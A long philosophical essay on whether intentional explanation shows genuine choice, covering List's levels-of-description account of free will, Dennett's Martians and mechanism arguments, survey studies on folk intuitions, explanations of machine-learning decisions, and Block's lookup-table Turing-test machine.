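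In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List gives three answers to the charge that the openness is only ignorance. First, if we are realists about what the higher-level sciences describe, we should also be realists about the possibilities they describe. Second, his claim is that the macrostate leaves two futures open, and neither fixing nor discovering the microstate changes that. Third, there may be no bottom level whose description takes priority over the others. List and the mathematician Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

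The second answer is correct. The diner's beliefs and goals alone leave her order open, whatever anyone knows. Even an observer who knows that she is in state *a*, and so will order soup, can see this. But few people who worry about determinism would deny it. They want to know whether she could have ordered salad given everything that was true of her at noon, including that she was in state *a*.

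Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, traces the disagreement to how List defines what is possible for an agent. On List's definition, only the agent's past as described at the level of beliefs and goals limits what is possible for her. An incompatibilist thinks that the physical past limits it as well. Birch argues that List's definition therefore assumes compatibilism, so his model cannot be an argument for that view and at most represents it in a precise form.

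Birch also shows how an incompatibilist could use an extended version of List's framework. He adds a principle that a future is possible for an agent only if it is physically possible. Given determinism, the initial state of the universe, the laws of physics and the function σ together entail that the diner orders soup. No future in which any of those three is different is possible for her, so she has no possible future in which she orders salad.

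List had called arguments of this kind a category mistake because they mix claims about physics with claims about agents. Birch replies that List has to mix them himself when he says that physical states determine agential ones. Ordinary speakers mix them too. It makes sense for someone to say that she can try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating, although mutation is a physical event. Birch allows that a compatibilist may escape the argument by rejecting the added principle, and he expects List to object that the principle changes the meaning of "can".

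Gebharter could face a version of Birch's complaint, because asking what is possible given the actual microstate already treats the microstate as limiting what the agent can do. Neither side can use calculation to settle what we should hold fixed. List's best argument for holding fixed only the agent's psychology and surroundings rests on how people use the word "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that "can" always means "can in view of" something, which the context usually supplies. We can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. Kratzer thought that when a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, the judge does not mean in view of every fact about the situation, because the answer would then be trivially no. List concludes that the judge means in view of the murderer's capacities as an agent.

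This is plausible about judges, and it makes agential possibility a respectable meaning of "could have done otherwise", but it does not show that no other meaning matters. An incompatibilist can reply that judges ask about agential possibility because nobody could answer the harder question about physical possibility.

### Why a branching description is not enough

Even compatibilists should hesitate to infer that a system has options just because a coarse description of it leaves several outcomes open. Lumifer's short program prints one of two words depending on a random number. Suppose the number comes from a deterministic formula and our description of the program leaves the number out. The program then has the same structure as the diner in the table, with one macrostate, two hidden microstates and two results, but it still doesn't look like something that chooses.

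List answers that there is more than one kind of indeterminism. Some of it is chance, as in statistical physics. In the sciences of human behaviour it comes from having options, since researchers distinguish what an agent could choose from what she will choose, often for intelligible reasons. Nobody needs this distinction to explain the scrap of code, and the code's output does not depend on anything it intends. Having a second option does not turn a choice into luck either. Luther's beliefs and values made sense of his refusal, he acted on an intention, and without that intention he would have done something else. List thinks this is enough to make the refusal his own, although he could have given in.

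The model with two levels of description is therefore only what List calls a "proof of concept". It shows that options at the level of agency can coexist with determinism in physics. Showing that a particular system has options first requires good reason to describe it as an agent, which depends on whether an intentional model best explains that system.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether such explanations need real options or only options that the agent imagines. For example, a thirsty man who believes there is a beer in the fridge walks to the kitchen whether or not there is one. List replies that economists already distinguish the options available to a consumer from the smaller "consideration set" she pays attention to, and that this distinction would be pointless if all options were imaginary. He adds that if they were, everyone who deliberates would be systematically mistaken.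 Neither reply is decisive. The economists' distinction shows that some options, such as a jar on a shelf, exist outside the agent's mind, but a determinist can agree that the jar is there and still deny that the shopper could have taken it. And incompatibilists who deny free will already think that deliberation involves a mistake of this kind.

### Predictable choices

The usefulness criterion connects choice with successful prediction, while many people associate free choice with being hard to predict. On this point, List agrees with the criterion. He doesn't like alcohol, so he orders a soft drink whenever he goes to a restaurant, and his friends can predict this because they know his reasons. Their knowledge doesn't prevent him from ordering wine. A person can be very likely to do one thing and still be able to do another.

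List can allow only limited predictability. In the formal model, wine is open to him only if some physical state that would realise his present beliefs and goals leads to his ordering it. If none does, his psychology determines his order, and he accepts that determinism at the psychological level would refute the kind of free will he defends. He doesn't expect psychologists to discover such determinism. Genes, upbringing and education explain only part of the variation in what people do, and decision theorists recognise that people sometimes act against their own preferences.

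Computer programs may cause List more trouble. Suppose a program rates thirty options and always takes the one with the highest rating. An intentional model of the program includes all thirty options, and List has argued that such models presuppose real alternatives. But if we count the ratings among the program's beliefs and goals, as seems natural, its macrostate is compatible with only one action, so by the formal definition it has no alternatives. We could restore the other twenty-nine by choosing a coarser description that leaves out the ratings, but we would need a reason to prefer that description other than that it gives the answer we want. An intentional model that predicted a system perfectly would be the best possible evidence for Dennett, but for List it could be evidence that the system fails one of his three conditions.

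### Clearly superior to its rivals

Almost anything will fit an intentional model if someone tries hard enough, so List needs a threshold. He proposes that we should ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as a choice-making agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. He uses this to exclude thermostats and chess computers, which we can explain well in other terms. People meet the threshold because we often can't explain what they do without treating them as agents. He adds that an AI system could also meet it if its complexity made other explanations "practically infeasible".

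Whether a mechanical explanation is feasible depends on who is explaining. If an engineer with better tools could explain the system from its algorithm, she would not need the intentional model, even though we would. Dennett's definition may then imply that the system is an agent for one observer and not for another. The realist version avoids that result, because two people may have different evidence about the same fact. But its defenders still have to say why our inability to calculate what the system will do is evidence of anything in the system, since we would find a sufficiently complicated machine hard to explain mechanically whether or not it could choose.

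The comparison with gravity does not support this view. Physicists need gravity to explain why the planets stay in their orbits, not to save themselves work, and calculating faster would not remove that need. But a being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict the diner's every movement without considering her beliefs and goals.

List has a better argument than infeasibility, and he illustrates it with two taxi rides. On Monday one driver takes him to Victoria Station at his request, and on Tuesday another takes him to King's Cross, also at his request. A physical explanation of the two journeys would describe different brains, different cars and different routes, and would make it hard to see what the journeys had in common. On an intentional explanation, each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there. We can also use this explanation to work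 out what would have happened if he had asked for Euston. The intentional explanation is better partly because it saves effort, but also because it picks out the states on which the outcome depends, as the two counterfactuals require. Even with a faster computer, the exact state of the driver's brain would not be a difference-making cause.

List also argues that a purely physical explanation of what people do may be impossible in principle. If a system can be in infinitely many physical states, there are more sets of those states than there are finite expressions in any language, so almost all the sets have no finite description in physical terms. The states that would realise a given belief form one such set, and List thinks it would be exceptional if physicists could describe it. This argument does not transfer easily to computers. A program's memory can be in only a finite, though enormous,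 number of states, so one could in principle describe any set of them by listing its members. The claim that a digital system's algorithm cannot explain what it does must therefore rest on the list being too long for the explainer to handle.

A system's actions vary systematically with its goals and representations across many circumstances, and this is the part of List's evidence that does not depend on the explainer. It is very close to what Dennett called a real pattern. List and Dennett could agree about everything they observed in the same machine and still disagree about whether there was a further capacity behind the pattern. List argues that there is one because scientists treat organisms, markets and the weather as real on similar grounds.

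### Whether some machines already meet the conditions

List asked what free will in a machine would require, but did not claim that any existing machine has it. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Frank Martela (2025) of Aalto University in Finland builds on Dennett and List to argue that some agents based on language models do have "functional free will", the kind we look for by observing what an entity does. These agents combine a language model with memory, planning and a means of acting. They set goals for themselves, break these down into plans, and adjust their tactics in response to what happens.

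According to ZME Science, Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He found that both seem to meet all three conditions. The Debrief reports that he examined only these two cases, although he thinks the approach applies much more broadly. It quotes him as saying that we "need to assume" free will in the latest agents to understand and predict them.

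The fictional drone can show what the conditions would imply for a machine that met them, but not that any machine does. Voyager is a better test of whether we need to attribute beliefs and desires to a machine. Someone who knows how Voyager was designed can take the design stance and predict that when it finishes one task, it will ask the language model for another, but she may not know which task it will be. If she attributes to Voyager a desire for a pickaxe and a belief that it has no wood, she can predict that it will look for a tree, and that it will try another if the first is out of reach. If such predictions kept proving correct, the intentional model would do more than restate the design. To meet List's threshold, it would also have to be clearly better than the best account that the designers could give of the same behaviour, including Voyager's mistakes.

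List describes Martela's approach as broadly consistent with his own, but he would not draw Martela's distinction between "functional" and "physical" free will. The distinction may suggest that a machine with functional free will has a lesser version of something that physics could in principle reveal. List thinks physics could reveal no such thing, in machines or in people, because free will exists only at the level of agency.

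The philosopher Sven Nyholm has raised a different doubt, about whether machines act on their own. A self-driving car goes nowhere until somebody gives it a destination, so Nyholm would treat its driving as part of a collaboration that humans start and supervise. List replies that a system may choose while it is active even if it does nothing between tasks, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a drone that patrols a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody specified in advance. He regards a system's initiative as a matter of degree, along with its range of options and its control over them.

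## The view that talk of choice marks the limits of our knowledge of mechanism

List and Dennett disagree about what lies behind the pattern in a person's behaviour, but neither thinks the pattern would vanish just because somebody learned how her brain works. The LessWrong commenter who compared people with light switches suggested that perhaps we say someone chose only when we can't trace the causes of what she did. If so, with enough understanding of the mechanism, we would no longer need the word "choice" for people, just as we don't need it for switches.

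### The case for the ignorance view

In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Baruch Spinoza wrote that people think themselves free because they are aware of what they do and ignorant of what causes them to do it. There is much to support this view. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, so he could protect his water pump by making some other path more obvious to it. The advice is good, but someone who can calculate where the current will go doesn't need to talk about what lightning wants. Engineers don't need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat either. Even engineers sometimes say that a space probe is trying to do something, but Dennett admitted that a critic could attribute this to "human epistemic frailty" too. People may just be the systems whose behaviour we are furthest from being able to work out.

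We also seem to stop speaking of choice when we find a cause. Dennett's *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973, reprinted in Watson's collection *Free Will*, 1982) gives two examples. In one, a doctor shows that what looked like a well-aimed kick came from an epileptic discharge in the kicker's brain, and nobody still asks what he had against his victim. In the other, an otherwise normal man can't or won't say the word "father". A psychoanalyst blames unconscious hatred, while a layman suspects a bet that he can go a year without saying it. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and we drop both explanations. The philosopher John Hospers concluded more generally that the more thoroughly we know what caused someone's behaviour, the more we tend to exempt him from responsibility.

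In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, the philosopher Norman Malcolm took this line of thought to its extreme. He imagined a complete theory of the nervous system, from which one could deduce every movement of a person's body. If a man walks across a room, it makes no difference to the theory whether he meant to open a window, or even whether he meant to walk. Malcolm then imagined playing catch with a small boy, who drops the ball and runs after it. A technician who knows the theory predicts each movement of the boy's limbs without considering where the ball is, and does so more accurately than anyone who assumes that the boy wants it. If such demonstrations became common, Malcolm thought, we would regard more and more people as mechanisms, until we no longer thought that desires influenced anyone else's behaviour.

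These cases don't yet show that we stop speaking of choice because we know the causes. Watson accuses Hospers of a hasty induction. Hospers took his examples from psychoanalysis, where people's motives are deeply hidden from them, and that might be reason enough to excuse them whether or not anything determined what they did. In the lesion case, too, the neurosurgeon has found a cause, but he has also found that the man would have failed to say "father" whatever he wanted. Perhaps we stop speaking of choice only when we learn that someone's beliefs and goals made no difference to what he did. To separate these two explanations, we need an observer who knows all the causes of some behaviour in which beliefs and goals do make a difference.

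### Nozick's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett by imagining observers who never need to ascribe a belief to anyone. They are Martians so much more intelligent than us that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. On Wall Street they see clouds of particles rather than brokers, bids and sell orders, and they know enough physics to predict, days in advance, which ink marks will record the closing value of the Dow Jones index.

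If being a believer means being a system that observers need the intentional stance to predict, then for the Martians we are not believers. Dennett wanted to avoid this result, but anyone who holds the ignorance view about choice should welcome it. The Martians understand our mechanism as electricians understand that of switches, and they can predict what we do without saying that anyone chose anything.

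Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern if they predicted people's actual movements without seeing what could have replaced them. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have dialled with another finger or used different words, or a colleague could have made the call, and the effect on the market would have been the same. There are indefinitely many physical ways to order 500 shares, just as there are indefinitely many ways to build a spark plug, and someone who thinks only one particular plug will fit has not understood the engine.

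Some features of the situation, on the other hand, could not have been different without changing what happened next. Had the broker believed that the company was about to go bankrupt, he would not have placed the order. Dennett says that at such points, which way people go depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and on none of the countless other ways in which they may be alike or different. (List's two counterfactuals express much the same idea.)

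To show how much the Martian is missing, Dennett has him compete with a human at prediction. They both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She says, "Oh, hello dear," and learns that her husband will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same thing, but he has had to calculate far more, including how the car would slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. To a Martian without the intentional stance, the human's success would look like magic, because she seems to know nothing about any of this, yet she somehow knew that the person who got out at the shop would get back into the car.

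Dennett noticed a flaw in the story. By competing with the human, the Martian treats her as someone who has made a prediction and wants to win. He could fail to recognise that humans have beliefs and goals, but he must have the concepts of belief and goal. Dennett argued that if Martians form theories and communicate with each other, they must view themselves as intentional systems.

The reply shows that an observer can predict every event and still not know why a much cruder method of prediction works. Whatever makes that method work is in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and the Martian's knowledge of physics does not remove it. This refutes the claim that intentional models describe only their users' ignorance.

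Dennett's story about the Martian leaves the critic several replies. The Martian could recalculate the next hour a million times, with slightly different traffic each time, and find that a bottle of wine arrives in almost every case. He would then know how stable the outcome was without mentioning Mr Gardner's wishes. Dennett says that the patterns in human behaviour are describable from the intentional stance and "only from that stance", but his story shows only that a list of the actual physical events leaves them out. Outcomes can also be stable where nothing chooses. If a child drops a marble into a bowl and predicts that it will end up at the bottom, a Martian who only traces every bounce should find her success as magical as the prediction about the wine. A critic who applies the word "choice" only where an observer needs it to predict behaviour can still say that the Martian doesn't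 need it.

### Two explanations of one movement

The Martians have a complete physical explanation of the broker's call, and we have an intentional one. Malcolm believed that verifying such a physical explanation would refute the intentional one. Dennett argued in *Mechanism and Responsibility* that the two need not compete.

His argument starts with a desk calculator. Someone asks whether it will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6, so we work it out on paper and say yes. If he then tells us that his wife designed it and that she is no mathematician, we can't assume that the design is good, and we have to study her blueprints. If he has just dropped the calculator, we can't assume that it works as designed either, and we have to look at its parts. Each time we set an assumption aside without adopting the opposite one. When we predict from physics alone, we assume nothing about whether the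 machine is good at arithmetic. Even if we learn from physics that it was bound to print 108, its answer is still correct.

Dennett thought the two kinds of explanation nevertheless seem to conflict partly because we rarely bother with physical explanations of complicated things unless something has gone wrong, so we come to associate them with failure. He thought philosophers' liking for simple examples also contributes. If a surgeon can explain in one sentence why a man doesn't say "father", we have grounds for thinking that the man had no reasons for not saying it. But if a physiologist hands us twenty volumes and says that they describe the control system for all of the man's behaviour, we have no such grounds, because the volumes may explain how he weighs his reasons.

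The wasp *Sphex* is an example of a damaging discovery. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the edge of her burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, and comes out to fetch it. This looks thoughtful until an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She then drags it back to the edge and goes in to check again, and on one occasion she did this forty times. Dennett imagines improving the wasp by adding a routine for each situation that defeats her. Even long after she stopped looking mechanical, she would be the same kind of system as before, only more complex, and there would always be some situation for which she had no routine. If people are finite mechanisms too, it follows that they are imperfectly rational, which we already knew. The evidence against the real wasp is that she fails where a creature that simply wanted the cricket inside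 would succeed, and an observer can see this without knowing anything about her nerves.

Dennett held that an argument is itself a cause, in reply to the claim that one can argue with a person but not with a chain of causes. An argument moves the air and then the listener's eardrums, with further effects deep in the brain. Some causes, however, bypass the listener's understanding. If someone creeps up behind you and yells "Flinch, please!", you will flinch, but you won't have granted a request. So acting for a reason and merely reacting involve different kinds of causal route, and a good physiologist would be better able than the rest of us to tell which one an action had taken.

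The same distinction applies to beliefs. In another of Dennett's examples, a neurosurgeon implants in a man called Tom the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When somebody at a party asks for the brother's name, Tom can't recall a name or a face, and he realises that he is an only child. He gives up the belief because he can still reason. In a second version, Tom insists both that he is an only child and that he has a brother in Cleveland, and no evidence will change his mind. Here the operation has damaged his ability to respond to reasons, and Dennett would not hold him responsible for what he did as a result. The belief has the same known mechanical cause in both versions, so that cause can't be what excuses Tom in the second.

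Malcolm also had an argument that does not depend on such cases. He reasoned that if mechanism is true of me, I never say anything for a reason, so I can't have rational grounds for saying that mechanism is true. Dennett agreed that nobody can give up the intentional stance towards everyone, including themselves, because to assert anything is to treat oneself as having reasons. But our need for the intentional stance doesn't show that mechanism is false of people, because intentional and mechanistic explanations are compatible.

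Dennett also borrowed a point from the physicist Donald MacKay that gives the ignorance view a little support. No system that processes information can hold a complete and true description of itself. Another person could perhaps calculate everything I will do, but telling me the result would change the conditions on which she based the calculation. So no complete forecast of my future is one I would be right to accept, and I can never replace all my deliberation with prediction. This may be part of why we think of our futures as open. The limit does not stop people from correctly predicting many of their own decisions in ordinary life.

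### What the physiologist should say in the morning

The LessWrong commenter thought that better knowledge would make talk of human choices seem silly, but also that the usefulness of such talk is a fact about people. Ignorance of a mechanism isn't enough to make the talk useful, so it isn't what separates people from switches. A small child has no idea what is behind the plate on the wall, but she gains nothing by supposing that the switch wants the lamp lit. She notices that the light comes on when the lever goes up. Forecasters are often unsure what the weather will do, yet, as Dennett remarked, nobody makes progress by asking what clever move the wise old West Wind will make next. Knowledge doesn't always make the talk useless either, as the chess machine in the Game of Life showed.

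Talk of a switch's choices is silly because of what switches are like, not because we know how they work. To understand a person "as well as" a switch, we would have to know all the relevant causes and be able to keep track of them. A physiologist who learned overnight how her neighbour works would know the causes, but without superhuman powers of calculation she could not use them to predict that he will walk his dog before he sets off. Even if she could calculate fast enough, his walk would still depend on his wanting to take it, just as it did before she learned how he works. She would need to know this to explain how the postman predicts the walk correctly, or to persuade her neighbour to take her dog too.

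We can therefore accept the commenter's second claim, but the first is true only in a weaker form. Someone with complete knowledge of a person and unlimited powers of calculation would not need to speak of choices to predict what that person does. This would not mean that the person made no choices. An incompatibilist may still object that the neighbour has only an agential possibility of staying at home, but this objection is about determinism and would be just as strong if nobody knew anything about his brain.

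However, the commenter said only that talk of choice would *seem* silly. Malcolm described a similar reaction of his own in a postscript. He admitted that he had not really proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other. But when he thought of the sounds a person makes as having causes in the nervous system, they tended to stop seeming like speech, especially if he imagined a technician controlling them. He wondered whether some misleading picture was responsible.

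### How people react to descriptions of mechanism

Psychologists and philosophers have studied how common Malcolm's reaction is and what causes it. *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (Nahmias, 2006) proposes that most people are worried by the idea that their actions come from processes that bypass their conscious deliberations and plans, rather than by determinism itself, and that describing actions in terms of mechanisms easily suggests this idea. In earlier surveys, Nahmias and his colleagues described deterministic universes in three different ways to hundreds of people. Depending on the scenario, between two thirds and four fifths said that agents in these universes act of their own free will and are morally responsible.

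Nahmias then asked 99 college students to imagine that the universe is created over and over, with the same starting conditions and the same laws. Each student read about three events, in varying order, and said for each whether everything, including that event, would happen the same way every time.

| Event | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning hits a particular tree | 42 | 49 | 8 |
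| A woman orders vanilla ice cream rather than chocolate | 36 | 52 | 11 |
| A woman decides to steal a necklace | 36 | 55 | 8 |

Thirty students answered "yes" to all three questions and forty answered "no" to all three. Only nine thought that the lightning would strike the same tree every time but that the women's decisions could vary. So at least 40 of the 52 who thought that the ice cream order might come out differently thought the same about the lightning, and presumably none of them believed that the lightning chose its tree. If so, believing that an outcome isn't fixed is not enough to make people see a choice. Nahmias acknowledges that the wording leaves some doubt. He asked whether everything would be the same, so a student may have answered "no" about the lightning while thinking of human decisions elsewhere in the universe.

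Other researchers have found people much more willing to say that determinism rules out responsibility. Nichols and Knobe report that people overwhelmingly say so when the question is abstract, but that far fewer do when it arouses their emotions. Nahmias suspects that the way the universes were described affected the answers. Participants compared a deterministic universe with one in which a human decision "does not have to happen the way it does", so they could easily have concluded that in the deterministic universe each decision has to happen no matter what.

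The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a result that fits this suspicion, first found by Murray and Nahmias and since replicated many times. People who are told that everything in a universe is determined tend to say that what a person does there would not depend on her beliefs and values, but that a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. The blog concludes that people take human action to work in a radically different way from computers, so that determinism would disrupt the person but not the computer. This is a mistake about determinism, since a fully determined diner who hated soup would still order something else. People who make this mistake withdraw the word "choice" because they wrongly think the causes leave out beliefs and values, not because they understand the causes.

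A more direct test of the ignorance view is to describe to people a technology that predicts actions from brain activity. If ordinary people thought of the self as something beyond the brain, most of them should say that nobody could build such a device, or that it would rule out free will. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* describes an experiment of this kind in which both predictions failed. How much this counts against the ignorance view depends on whether the participants accepted that the device was never wrong, or assumed that people could sometimes act against its predictions.

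Hospers's principle also resembles the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for a mental one. Kim said that his argument relied on a perfectly intuitive understanding of causation. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, tested in three experiments whether laypeople have the intuitions that the argument needs, and found little evidence that they do. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found, however, that changing how capable of choosing a particular agent seemed strongly affected people's moral judgements, while changing their general beliefs about free will had no effect.

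These studies all examine when people ascribe choice and when they stop ascribing it. They can't show whether people are right to stop. But they do weaken one defence of the ignorance view. Its supporters can't simply claim that everybody would stop ascribing choice to a person if we fully understood the causes of that person's behaviour, because many people don't, and some of those who do have misunderstood the case.

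### Explaining the decisions of machines

We are in something like the Martians' position with neural networks, the programs behind much of today's AI. Engineers can read every number inside a network and calculate its output for any input. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls such a system tractable, but he distinguishes tractability from two kinds of understanding that simpler programs allow. We can take in a small statistical model all at once and inspect a long list of rules piece by piece. We can do neither with a large network, and Zerilli puts human beings in the same category. He adds that somebody could simulate an agent and predict its behaviour with high confidence without being any closer to understanding why it behaved that way.

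Zerilli is mainly interested in people who want to know whether a machine's decision about them was justified. He argues that in many cases they need only an intentional explanation that is short enough to understand and predicts the system's responses to other inputs much better than chance. We accept this kind of explanation from human officials. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what it was trying to protect and what it believed the buildings would do. They don't ask how the councillors' brains produced the decision. Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more from a machine that has taken over an official's job.

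One of Zerilli's examples is a network that had learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Researchers found that it relied on whether there was snow in the picture, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is a complete intentional explanation of its mistake, and makes it obvious that its reason was a bad one. A list of the network's internal connections would be far more detailed but would make this harder to see. Zerilli means that something in the machine plays the same role in predicting it as a belief plays in predicting a person, not that the network literally has beliefs.

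This falls well short of showing that the network chooses. Zerilli concedes that the goals of such systems are rather trivial. A program that scores prisoners for their risk of reoffending has the goal of scoring prisoners, and almost everything useful in the intentional model comes from the beliefs it attributes to the program. He also allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs would serve equally well if it were as brief and accurate. He assumes that the systems he discusses, which learn from labelled examples to classify or score things, are too simple to have hidden motives. His argument can't be extended to a more capable system without checking that assumption.

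Sometimes a deeper explanation is necessary. Engineers need one to repair a fault or improve the system, and users may need one to interpret a machine's reasons. For example, one system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, but this was because hospitals treat such patients more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the system "believed" asthma to be a good sign might have sent those patients home.

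Even an explanation that predicts well can be wrong about what the machine uses. Suppose a program scores prisoners by their age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately, and Zerilli thinks this would make it valuable, because it would have picked up a real correlation. But race was never one of the program's inputs, so an engineer could not delete it from them.

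## The view that the same behaviour can come with or without a mind

Some philosophers think a whole intentional model can be wrong in the same way as the race-based explanation of the prisoners' scores. It might predict everything a system says and does even though nothing in the system corresponds to the beliefs and goals in the model. If so, taking the same stance toward two systems with the same input-output function isn't always justified, and a machine could order soup exactly as the diner does without choosing it.

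### A stored reply to every remark

The best-known example is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It is meant to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, say an hour, and tries to tell which is which.

The machine's programmers start with every string of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour, a finite number because English has a finite number of words. They keep only the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and record these on tape. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a particular person giving them, such as Block's suggestion, his Aunt Bertha.

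The machine only looks up its replies on the tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine searches for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine searches for strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

Suppose the judge asks whether the machine would prefer soup or steak, and it types that it would like soup because its teeth hurt. Half an hour later, he offers it a toffee. If we ascribe to the machine a belief that its teeth hurt and a desire to avoid pain, we can predict that it will decline. We will probably be right, since the machine replies as a sensible Aunt Bertha would, and she would remember that her teeth hurt. Even an engineer who knows exactly how the machine works would do better to ask what Bertha would say than to search the tape. The intentional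 model is therefore useful in many conversations, and the usefulness criterion implies that the machine chose the soup.

Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". By "intelligence" he meant having any thought or reason at all, not cleverness. When the machine makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the tape. If Block is right, it is hard to see how the machine could choose anything for a reason. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a thesis he called psychologism.

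Block accepted that creatures who work differently from us can be intelligent. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His thesis was that at least one kind of processing is too simple to count as intelligent, and he admitted that he couldn't say much about the "richness" that the machine lacks.

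To show that we already think this way, Block described a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. His play is brilliant, and an observer could predict it by assuming that he wants to win and sees far ahead. Once we learn his method, we stop regarding his moves as evidence of his intelligence, and nobody would accuse us of changing the meaning of the word "intelligence".

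Block extended the example beyond typing. He argued that an intelligent creature could have eyes that work like a film camera, sending its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The creature could receive only a finite number of different series in an hour, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each one. A robot with such a list could sit in a restaurant, read the menu and order soup.

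### More conversations than atoms

One objection is that nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many strings. If a conversation contains 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are (10<sup>4</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>400</sup> possible strings. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even if one atom could store a whole string, the programmers would need 10<sup>320</sup> universes. Most of the strings are nonsense, but even if only one in 10<sup>100</sup> made sense, there would still be 10<sup>300</sup> to store.

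Block's own estimate was larger because he allowed a full hour. He supposed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings. He also described a machine that uses much less tape because it stores a branching tree, with just one reply to each thing the judge might say. Even so, on Block's figures there are 10<sup>75</sup> possible sequences for the judge's first five remarks and 10<sup>90</sup> for the first six. A machine that needed one atom for each branch would run out of atoms during the sixth exchange.

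Block replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defined a bachelor as an unmarried man less than three metres tall, we could refute the definition by describing a taller bachelor, without having to find one. Block added that if matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible, creatures the size of electrons could do the recording, and the tapes might even fit inside a head. Even if physics forbids this, he argued, human psychology could still be the same in a world with different physics.

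Block was less convincing when he suggested that some version of the machine might be physically possible. He proposed restricting the judge to Basic English, with its 850 words, and adding tricks like those of ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words. Most people also get bored or confused during a long test, so the machine wouldn't have to be perfect. But Block conceded that such tricks only delay the explosion in the number of branches, and a machine that relied on them heavily might no longer reply as a person would to every possible remark.

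A single conceivable counterexample would refute the claim that choosing is nothing more than being usefully and voluminously predictable as choosing. But someone who claims only that usefulness justifies us in speaking of choice can accept Block's example of a merely conceivable machine. We are justified in trusting a driving licence although forgeries are conceivable, and List could similarly treat the machine as a case in which good evidence misleads.

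List would still have to explain why the machine has no real capacity to choose. Suppose we say that the machine "believes that Bertha's teeth hurt" whenever it is at a place on the tape where she has sore teeth. At most of these places it would have declined the toffee, and anywhere else on the tape it might have accepted. This "belief" therefore seems to make a difference to the reply in the way List's two counterfactuals require. To exclude it, he would need a stricter account of what it takes for a state to represent something.

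### Thinking done in advance

In 1978, three years before Block published his argument, Dennett responded to an earlier version at a conference. He suggested that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the resources required. The tree in Block's machine grows exponentially.

Block answered that anyone who makes this amendment already concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside. He also found "averts" ambiguous. If it means "postpones for long enough", a big enough machine might qualify. If it means "avoids altogether", people might not qualify, since our own methods may work only because our tasks are short. The worry about a big enough machine is weak in practice, since nothing made of atoms could postpone the explosion beyond a few remarks.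 But Block was right about the concession, because someone who requires efficient processing no longer holds that the input-output function alone determines whether something is intelligent.

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) denied that merely logical possibilities matter. He asked what physicists would do if they found something that attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment of a magnet. They would not spend long on whether to call it a magnet, because their whole theory depends on attraction and alignment occurring together. Dennett thought the same of minds. If he ever met a convincing believer with nothing suitable inside, he would worry far less about what to call it than about the failure of his theory.

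This is a reasonable way to defend a scientific theory, and it explains why Dennett could rely on behaviour without thinking that internal workings are irrelevant. He agreed that a brain full of sawdust couldn't sustain beliefs, and he held that in the actual world only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass the Turing test. But this makes successful prediction a very reliable sign of suitable internal workings, which is closer to List's position than to the claim that choosing is nothing more than being predictable as choosing.

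Dennett also denied that relying on stored answers shows a lack of intelligence. A sensible navigator takes a book of completed calculations to sea. We might admire Oscar Wilde less if we learned that he lay awake every night composing replies to remarks someone might make, but the witticisms would still be his. Dennett didn't see why it should matter whether someone does the work of thinking during the conversation or beforehand.

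This is right for Wilde, who composed the replies himself and would have to recognise when one of them was apt. Block's machine, however, did not compose its replies. Dennett allowed that if we found a contestant looking up its replies, we might be unsure who the intelligent agent was, and would know only that intelligence had gone into them. Intelligent behaviour would then still be evidence of a mind somewhere, but when the machine says "soup", the one who chose the word may have been a programmer, years earlier. This doesn't settle whether the system in front of us chooses, which the usefulness criterion was supposed to determine.

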